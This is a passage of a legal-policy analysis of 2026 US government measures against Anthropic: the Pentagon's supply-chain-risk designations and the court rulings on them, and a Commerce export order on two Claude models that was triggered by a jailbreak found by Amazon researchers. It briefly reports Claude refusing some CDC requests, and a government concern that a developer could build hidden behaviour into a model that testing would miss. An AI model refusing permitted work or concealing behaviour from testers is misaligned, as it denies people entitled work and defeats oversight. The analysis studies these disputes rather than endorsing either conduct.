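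Chesney's approach seems the most useful for AI. Officials may know things that no company does about a foreign government's plans or its attempts to steal model weights. They have less of an advantage in judging what a model can do, because its developer has usually tested it for longer and knows how it was built. A court could reasonably defer to officials about a foreign government's plans and attempted thefts, and ask for test results about a model's capabilities.

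## The Pentagon's measures against Anthropic, February to December 2026

In early March 2026, the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Such a finding excludes a supplier from certain government contracts. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. These were the first security measures against an AI developer to reach the courts. A federal judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in September.

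### Two limits in a military contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the largely undisputed background in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed military users some activities it forbids to most customers, including offensive cyber operations, but its terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

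In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar language into all the department's AI contracts on January 9, 2026. Anthropic gave up most of its limits but kept two, on surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

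Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said no supplier would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

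### What the DPA could have compelled

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) interpreted the threat as referring to Title I of the act, which is far more coercive than the power to collect information behind Biden's reporting rule. Title I (50 U.S.C. § 4511) lets the president prioritize defense orders, compel contracts, and allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary.

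Under 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, a supplier may reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if the order is for an item or service it does not provide. It may also reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. The Commerce Department can override these rules.

How much these grounds would have helped Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon demanded.

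If Claude's servers were overloaded, the Pentagon might want its requests processed before those of commercial customers. Anthropic would have no obvious ground for refusing, because the Pentagon would be buying an existing service on existing terms. The power to demand this priority is routine, and nobody was arguing about it in February.

The actual demand was probably for access to Claude without the contractual limits. The government could argue that Claude is the same product whatever the contract allows. Lin's findings support that, since the limits on military use were purely contractual and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. But if only the terms differ, Anthropic could say that the Pentagon was refusing its regular terms of sale, which is a ground for rejection. It could also argue that unrestricted Claude is a service it doesn't sell to anyone. To get around both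 objections, the government could use the allocation power, which has broad language about conditions. Rozenshtein thinks that language somewhat favors the government, though presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War.

The Pentagon could have gone further and demanded a version of Claude without the refusals that Anthropic trains into it. That looks much more like a new product. The government could have pointed out that the DPA's definition of services includes the development of critical technology, but Baker argued before the dispute that if Congress wanted to make companies supply things they do not ordinarily supply, it should have said so clearly. In 2016, a federal magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, but that case concerned a general procedural law, whereas the DPA explicitly grants a power to compel. Anthropic could also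 have argued under the First Amendment that forced retraining made it express values it rejects, though the law on that question is unsettled.

A threat to use the Defense Production Act can work before any of this is settled, because giving in early can easily look safer than waiting for an order. The act carries criminal penalties, so a company that received an order would probably obey under protest and ask a judge for emergency relief. Its lawyers could not promise that it would win, and some of its competitors had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms.

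In this case the threat failed. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, and the Pentagon did not issue a DPA order. It could still try to issue one until the act expires on December 11, 2026, and after that date if Congress renews Title I without the limits in the pending DPA Modernization Act.

### From social media posts to two designations

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump wrote on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, that would have barred Amazon and Google,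 both Pentagon contractors, from renting Anthropic the servers it runs on.

The formal decisions came on March 3. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, had found only one earlier public use of either law, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. The two laws differ in ways that later mattered in court:

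| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| **Source of the risk** | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| **Warning to the company** | None required | 30 days to respond, with an exception for urgent cases |
| **Milder measures** | The Pentagon must find that none is reasonably available | Same |
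| **Court** | Ordinary federal courts, with a bar on some review if the Pentagon limits disclosure | Direct petition to the D.C. Circuit |

Neither law authorizes a ban on all commercial dealings with a supplier, and Hegseth could not use section 3252 to bind other departments. Many of them still followed the instruction in Trump's post, although nobody had identified a statute that authorized it. The Treasury, the State Department and NASA were among those that canceled or blocked Claude within days.

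Anthropic received notices of both designations on March 4, but not the reasoning behind them. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) gives March 19 as the date the company received the section 4713 determination, ten days after it sued. The public knows the Pentagon's reasons mainly because of the lawsuits.

### The government's case

Those reasons come largely from a four-page memo dated March 2 by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The memo and the government lawyers' arguments based on it make a more serious case than the social media posts do.

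The first argument is that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses can obstruct a lawful military operation. Congress and the courts set the limits on what the military may do, and elected officials answer for its choices within them. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception, which is not a practical way to run a war. Even Endrias and Rozenshtein, who thought the designation unlawful, accepted that a supplier with the power to restrict uses during operations creates a single point of failure, whatever its motives.

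The government's technical argument starts from the fact that nobody can tell everything a model will do by reading its weights. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. The government later dropped that claim and argued that the company could build its moral views into a future version in a way that testing would miss. A supplier that considers some lawful missions wrong has a motive to do this.

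Michael also cited two incidents. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and an Anthropic executive had questioned a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Neither incident is strong evidence. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation.

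Finally, the government argued that the Constitution does not oblige the military to buy from a company it distrusts, least of all during a war. The United States was fighting Iran when the dispute began. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, called the government's first court victory a victory for "military readiness".

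### The rulings in order

On March 26 Lin issued a preliminary injunction that blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on commercial activity and the section 3252 designation. She left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. The two sides later agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

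On April 8 the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. The two orders were compatible because they concerned different statutes. Under them, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems, but other agencies could use it and military contractors could use it for unrelated work.

The Washington judges heard arguments on May 19. Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation a "spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao were more worried about the technology. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

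On August 27, Lin gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims. She held that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it due process, exceeded its authority under section 3252 and acted arbitrarily. The government won on the claim that Trump had violated the separation of powers.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted 2 to 1 to uphold the other designation. Katsas, joined by Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorize the action.

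### How the courts judged the danger

Both courts accepted that officials deserve deference on national security. But Lin first asked whether the facts behind their prediction were true. Anthropic gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. An installed model also does not change by itself. To provide a different version, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use.

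The remaining fear was of a hidden flaw in a later model. Lin noted that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI model, so only the Pentagon's distrust set Anthropic apart. She thought officials' behavior showed they did not really believe the company was a saboteur. Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to keep supplying the military. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. By April, according to news reports she cited, the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

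At the May argument, Katsas was less interested in the installed version than in its successors. He said that AI in three months would be "totally different" from today's, and that everyone knew the Pentagon would need the newer model. This is a good answer to the evidence about static software, because a department that buys a new model every few months has to rely on the maker's good faith when testing can miss a flaw the maker has deliberately hidden.

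The Pentagon's case is weakest on evidence of bad faith. Anthropic stated its two restrictions openly, negotiated over them for months and offered to help install a competitor's product. A company planning sabotage would have had more reason to sign the contract and say nothing. The Pentagon could reply that it need not wait for proof when other suppliers are available. That is a sensible reason to change suppliers, which Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon could do, but less clearly a reason to declare the company a security risk.

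### Contract refusal or protected speech

The courts drew opposite conclusions from the same timeline. In the passages reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion harmed the company, but he found no causal connection between the advocacy and the exclusion. Anthropic had called for limits on military AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a contract. Negotiations continued after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and Hegseth acted only after the company refused his terms. Katsas gave little weight to the insults in Hegseth's post because the post also complained about the contract.

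Lin thought the government had been negotiating with Anthropic in private while preparing to punish it publicly. She relied heavily on the Michael memo. It stated that Anthropic's risk level rose partly because the company was using the talks for "public relations" and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", though criticizing the Pentagon in a newspaper does not make a model easier to sabotage.

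The legal tests also differed. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. Under the Ninth Circuit precedents that bind Lin, Anthropic had to show that speech was a substantial motive, and the government then had to prove it would have done the same thing anyway. Government lawyers made that harder to prove by telling Lin that the Pentagon feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. She inferred that Anthropic could not have escaped the exclusion by signing. The government could answer that Anthropic's refusal revealed the danger, but signing under threat would hardly have made the company more trustworthy.

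On this question, Lin had the better argument about the measures as a whole, because a ban on all business with military contractors is hard to explain as a purchasing decision. Katsas had a stronger case for the narrower measure before him, since a buyer who cannot get the terms it wants would normally stop buying.

### Statutory limits and fair procedure

Section 3252 concerns sabotage by "an adversary", and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition. Congress passed the law in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains exposed military systems to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". A company that publishes its contract terms does not fit that description well. The Pentagon also conceded procedural errors, and its record did not show which milder measures it had considered.

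Section 4713 applies to "any person", which made the government's case in Washington easier because it did not have to present an American company as an enemy. It still had to show a risk of sabotage or manipulation. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress's own statements about the law described different threats. According to Endrias and Rozenshtein, Congress was thinking of foreign-controlled companies such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Katsas could reply that Congress chose broader wording than it needed to cover those companies, and courts normally apply a law as it is worded.

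The objection matters beyond this case because every large model is opaque. If opacity and a dispute over terms justify a designation, the Pentagon could probably designate any AI supplier that insists on its own limits. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling broadens the meaning of "supply-chain risk" and leaves contractors unsure what the term covers.

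Lin applied the D.C. Circuit's nine-day-old *Hesai* ruling on due process, which entitled a Chinese company to notice and a chance to respond before the Pentagon listed it. She thought a hearing would have been especially useful to Anthropic because it could have corrected Michael's central mistake about access to installed models.

Five weeks after *Hesai*, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation in Anthropic's case. The two outcomes are hard to reconcile from the company's point of view, since an American supplier got less process before the government acted than a Chinese one did. One difference is that section 4713 lets an agency act first in urgent cases. The Pentagon later reconsidered its decision and had given Anthropic its answer by June 4. Still, the measure is hard to justify as urgent, because it let the department keep using Claude for up to six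 months.

### How much harm, and to whom

Lin counted the harm from all the measures against Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and Anthropic estimated that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government pointed to reports that Anthropic's revenue was growing in the spring, but Lin gave these reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. She also considered that other AI developers and contractors might keep quiet about military uses of AI after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

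In its April order, the D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion from Pentagon work. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* noted that the order was four pages long, compared with 43 for Lin's March ruling. Orders on emergency motions are normally short, and the court was not yet deciding whether the designation was lawful. Henderson joined the panel that refused to suspend the designation, then voted in September to strike it down.

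The courts diverged partly because they were reviewing different government actions under different laws. But they also disagreed about when officials may act on distrust of a company. Lin would require officials to explain what the company might do and why they believed it would. The majority in Washington thought it was enough that the company had refused an important contract term and that the technology was uncertain.

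Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, but most judges on the full D.C. Circuit are Democratic appointees, and some observers expect that court to view the case differently. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on October 13, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of November 20, the court had not announced a decision.

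## The export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026

While Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon's designations in court, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict the company's two newest models. On June 12, 2026, Commerce told Anthropic it needed a license to give any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone that evening. Commerce withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had decided whether letting a foreign national use a model over the internet is an export.

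### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model with different restrictions, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect risky requests and block the answer. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to defend computer systems. Government officials had helped test Fable 5 before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that they had approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

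Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company gave foreign nationals access to the models without a license. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply.

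Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for Americans too. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka argues that the damage would have been much smaller if the company had collected that information. But Anthropic had little legal reason to collect it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) had written in an opinion for a cloud computing company that such providers did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

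Anthropic made the order public, and Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that more than 100 American institutions were approved. Fable 5 stayed offline. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

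Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that Commerce could impose the requirement again "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments (quoted in Alberto, *Fable is Back*). The detailed terms of those commitments are not public.

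### Two accounts of the flaw

The dispute began after researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way of getting the model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Amazon took its concerns to the White House. The company is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes the administration's side, as given by David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and had imposed export controls as a last resort when the company refused.

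Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow technique that had revealed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company later added that Fable 5 had in one case produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. It gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and a Chinese model, and all eight produced the same demonstration.

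Anthropic has published evidence on how dangerous the jailbreak was, while the government has released none. But the company ran the comparison itself and covered only the examples in Amazon's report, so it does not show what a determined attacker might have achieved with the same method and more time. There is also no public record of what officials asked Anthropic to do before June 12, so it is hard to judge whether the company refused a reasonable request.

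The way the dispute ended gives Anthropic some further support. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic says the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's own testing office, judged both the new and the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. If the office thought that of the original safeguards, it is hard to see why a worldwide order could not have waited for a repair that took less than three weeks.

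### The legal grounds Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on one provision of ECRA and one of the EAR. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The section's examples of interim controls include telling a company that it needs a license, so Congress evidently expected Commerce to use "is informed" letters, the private notices that BIS had sent Nvidia and AMD in 2022. The section does not limit the controls to particular countries.

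But agencies are supposed to identify an emerging technology before controlling it, through a process that includes public comment. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick from two Democratic and two Republican members of the House, asked whether Commerce had done this and, if not, why it thought it could skip the step. Nobody could have commented on two models that were three days old. Commerce would have had to argue that it had already identified a broader category that included them, or that an interim control can come before the identification is complete. The second argument has some appeal, because a control delayed by months of comments would be of little use in an emergency. But it would let Commerce avoid the comment requirement whenever it wrote a letter instead of a rule.

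Section 744.22 of the EAR lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach, or serve the purposes of, a military-intelligence agency in one of several named countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. BIS can do this without public comment, even if the item is not on a control list. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported ability to find and exploit software flaws provided a factual basis for concern about this risk.

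Lutnick's order applied to every foreign national, including those from countries that section 744.22 does not name. It covered a Canadian programmer with no ties to military intelligence, even one working in San Francisco, because the deemed export rule treats a release to him as an export to Canada. If BIS could use section 744.22 to restrict exports to everyone, the section would not need to list countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the choice of section odd and notes that Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use that the models would serve.

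Commerce could reply that the section covers diversion through third countries. Semafor reported that officials were worried about Mythos partners with links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. A Chinese agency could also open an account through a front company in Canada. The risk of diversion would justify requiring licenses for suspicious partners, and perhaps for a whole country that was a known route to China. A ban on Anthropic's British engineers would be much harder to justify on that basis. When BIS used a neighboring section to restrict Nvidia's chips in 2022, the restriction covered all buyers in China and Russia but none in other countries.

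Even if one of these provisions was broad enough, it gave Commerce power only over exports, reexports and transfers within a foreign country. Anthropic let people use Fable 5 without sending them the model. Whether the order was lawful therefore depends largely on what, if anything, Anthropic exported.

### The weights

Weights are the easiest part of a model to fit into export law, and Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology item. But ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would not affect those users.

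It would affect foreign employees who work with the weights directly. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases technology or software when a foreigner inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. According to Learn Export Compliance's *What Happens in the Cloud Stays in the Cloud*, BIS said in a 2011 opinion that maintaining a cloud company's servers did not release customers' data to foreign staff, but that their access to other controlled software or technology could still require a license. A foreign engineer who opens a file of controlled weights could therefore need one.

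Anthropic could still argue that weights are not "technology". The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people cannot normally read. Weights are at least as hard to read. If a court treated them like object code, Anthropic could show them to a foreign engineer in San Francisco without a license, though it would still need one to send a controlled copy abroad. But BIS classified weights as technology in the unenforced AI Diffusion Rule, under the code 4E091, in which the E stands for technology.

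Rozenshtein points out that controlling staff access could also lock out some of the researchers a company needs to repair the flaw, and could make it harder for American developers to hire foreign talent. Lutnick's June 26 exemption for Anthropic's foreign employees avoided this problem for Mythos 5.

### Access to the running model

Suppose the Canadian programmer asks Fable 5 a question. He gets an answer but does not see the model's weights or source code, and he could not run the model himself afterwards. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes this as access to a capability without possession of the technology.

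BIS's earlier statements mostly suggest that this is not an export. In the 2009 opinion, it reasoned that a company renting out computing power does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to finished programs. When a foreign customer runs a program on an American server, the customer sends data in and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software". BIS applied this even to foreign government users of some encryption programs that would have needed a license if downloaded.

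A formal rule is more authoritative than the opinions, because they answered individual companies and BIS reserved the right to decide differently on different facts. In *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2016), BIS explained that an inspection counts as a release only if it actually reveals technology or source code, and that "theoretical or potential access" does not count. It also wrote that the EAR do not control services as such, apart from exceptions such as knowingly helping with missiles or with chemical and biological weapons.

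Commerce's best reply is that using software remotely has the same practical effect as having a copy. In 2014 Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that someone who runs Photoshop on a distant server uses it just as if it were on their own computer. Export controls exist to keep certain abilities from adversaries, and an intelligence agency that can use Mythos 5 to find software flaws does not need the weights. BIS was thinking of storage and office software when it wrote its opinions, and it could reasonably say that a system able to do the work of a skilled hacker is different.

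Commerce could also rely on the statute. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notes in the EAR that part 734 describes how far the government has used its authority, not how far that authority extends. ECRA's definition of "export" begins with the word "includes", which leaves some room for other kinds of transaction. But its examples are sending an item out of the country and releasing technology or source code, both of which BIS had interpreted narrowly for years. An agency may change its interpretation, but BIS would normally do that by amending the rule, and ECRA's exemption from the APA would have let it do so without asking for comment. Lutnick instead applied the new interpretation to a single company, with penalties attached.

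The most technical argument for Commerce concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to Claude. If enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, Commerce could argue that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it slowly.

The Harvard Law Review essay relies on the object-code exclusion, under which giving a foreigner object code inside the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from it to source code. Likewise, the possibility of extracting technology from a model should not count as a release. This argument is good for foreigners in the United States but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code to another country is an export. For those users,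 Anthropic would do better to argue that a distilled model is an imitation and that the original never left the country. It could add that someone asking for help with a contract is not distilling anything. Distillation takes a very large number of queries, so limiting query volume or banning customers known to distill models would address the problem more directly than banning every foreigner.

The pending Remote Access Security Act also counts somewhat against Commerce, because its sponsors thought BIS needed new authority. Courts give little weight to a bill that only one chamber has passed, but BIS itself did not rely on the access theory in its November rule on foreign data centers.

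The essay suggests that Anthropic might have had another defense in section 734.7, which exempts published software from the EAR. That seems doubtful, because Anthropic let the public use Fable 5 but not copy or redistribute it. To call the model published, Anthropic would have to claim that giving people access to it is the same as giving them the software, which is close to what Commerce was arguing.

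### The outputs

The model's answers do leave the server and reach the user. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, and Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could meet this definition, for example if they helped someone build software for cyberattacks that the EAR already control. Providing such an answer would fit the ordinary meaning of "release", because the user receives it in writing. BIS allowed for this possibility in its 2014 opinion, when it warned that there "may be export of technology" even without an export of software.

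This theory gives Commerce its strongest claim over ordinary users, but the claim is narrow because most of what people ask a chatbot has nothing to do with a controlled item, and an answer that only repeats published information would usually be exempt. Lutnick imposed the license requirement on the two models as a whole. He did not mention particular kinds of answers, and according to Mayer Brown, he did not name any controlled item that the models were needed to develop or use.

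To justify a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest. The case would then have depended on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. That might have been a more sensible dispute, since a court could have compared both sides' test results. But the theory still has a gap, because an answer that nobody has requested yet is only potential access to technology, and BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access is not a release.

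Commerce therefore had a good legal case for controlling weights, a plausible one for controlling certain answers, and a weak one, on which the order depended, for controlling all use of a model by foreigners. Treasury might have tried to impose the same restriction under IEEPA, since its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. Anthropic could then have used the argument that defeated the first TikTok ban, which relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

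### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known lawsuit over the order came from a customer, Legion LegalTech. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its programmers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued in the federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential," saying it could not later regain the ground it was losing to competitors.

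MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion accused the government of exceeding its authority under both ECRA and IEEPA, and argued that the models and their answers were informational materials. Legion would have had to overcome ECRA's exemption from APA review, probably by arguing that access is not an export and that Commerce had therefore acted outside the statute. The government could have replied that Lutnick's order bound only Anthropic, and that Anthropic had itself chosen to cut off American customers. That reply would not have ended the case, because the order directly prevented Legion's Canadian programmers from using the model.

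Commerce withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, and Legion dropped the case once it had access again, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts. Legion could have tried to continue by arguing that Commerce had openly reserved the right to impose such controls again. Courts sometimes accept that argument when the government stops a disputed practice during a lawsuit. But a small company had little reason to pay for a test case when it no longer needed the court order it had asked for.

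Anthropic had a more direct claim than Legion but chose to negotiate. It was already suing the administration over the Pentagon's designations and had confidentially filed to go public. Its technical staff were meeting officials almost daily, and a lawsuit could easily have taken longer than the 18 days it took to reach an agreement.

### What the order achieved and what it lacked

Commerce removed two models from worldwide use within hours, which neither the DPA's information power nor a CFIUS review could have done. If a developer releases a model that actually lets beginners shut down power grids, a government that can act the same day will be much better placed than one that must first write a rule.

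The order also led to changes that BIS had no clear power to require. Export law lets the agency refuse a license, but not order a company to retrain a classifier. Anthropic had to settle with Commerce before it could sell its best product again, so it retrained the classifier and promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and to set aside computing power for official testing.

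But Lutnick never stated what a model had to be able to do before it needed a license. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce the examples in Amazon's report, but GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Without a stated standard, outsiders could not tell whether Commerce was responding to a danger or punishing a company the administration disliked. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the second interpretation when he celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. The four House members asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the criteria he would use to reverse it.

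Anthropic's customers received no warning, and the company received no formal hearing. Acting first can be reasonable in an emergency if a hearing follows soon afterwards, but Commerce provided no procedure for one. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's final letter also contains no criteria for reimposing the controls and no right of appeal.

The order was poorly matched to the stated danger. An American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and the order would have let Anthropic keep serving him if it could identify him as American. British testers and foreign companies lost a tool that some of them used for defense. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because the same government had been loosening controls on chips for China, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Commerce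 could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the flaw, or required a license only for certain kinds of cybersecurity work. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could also use a temporary category of the control list to publish technical criteria that would apply to every developer whose model met them.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, provided that Congress created a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Two days before the export order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, made government review voluntary and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet when Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump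 administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The order set no legal precedent on whether giving access to a model counts as an export. When the controls ended, BIS's three cloud opinions were still on its website, and Commerce had not published an interpretation to replace them. If a developer asks its lawyers today whether it may let a customer in Toronto use a new model, they will probably say that the regulations allow it, but that Commerce could still stop it by letter the same evening.

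## Pre-release review under an unpublished framework, June to December 2026

Commerce imposed its June export order on two models that customers were already using. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which asked developers to let officials examine the most capable models before release. The administration finished the detailed framework for these reviews in August but apparently has not published it.

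### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns defending computer systems against AI-enabled attacks. Section 3, which deals with new models, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to create a classified test and a voluntary framework.

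The test measures how capable a model is at cyber operations. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides whether a model has passed the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". Biden's reporting order had used training compute, which a developer can calculate in advance. Because the new test is secret, a developer has to ask whether its model is covered. The test also leaves out other dangers, so a model that was good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

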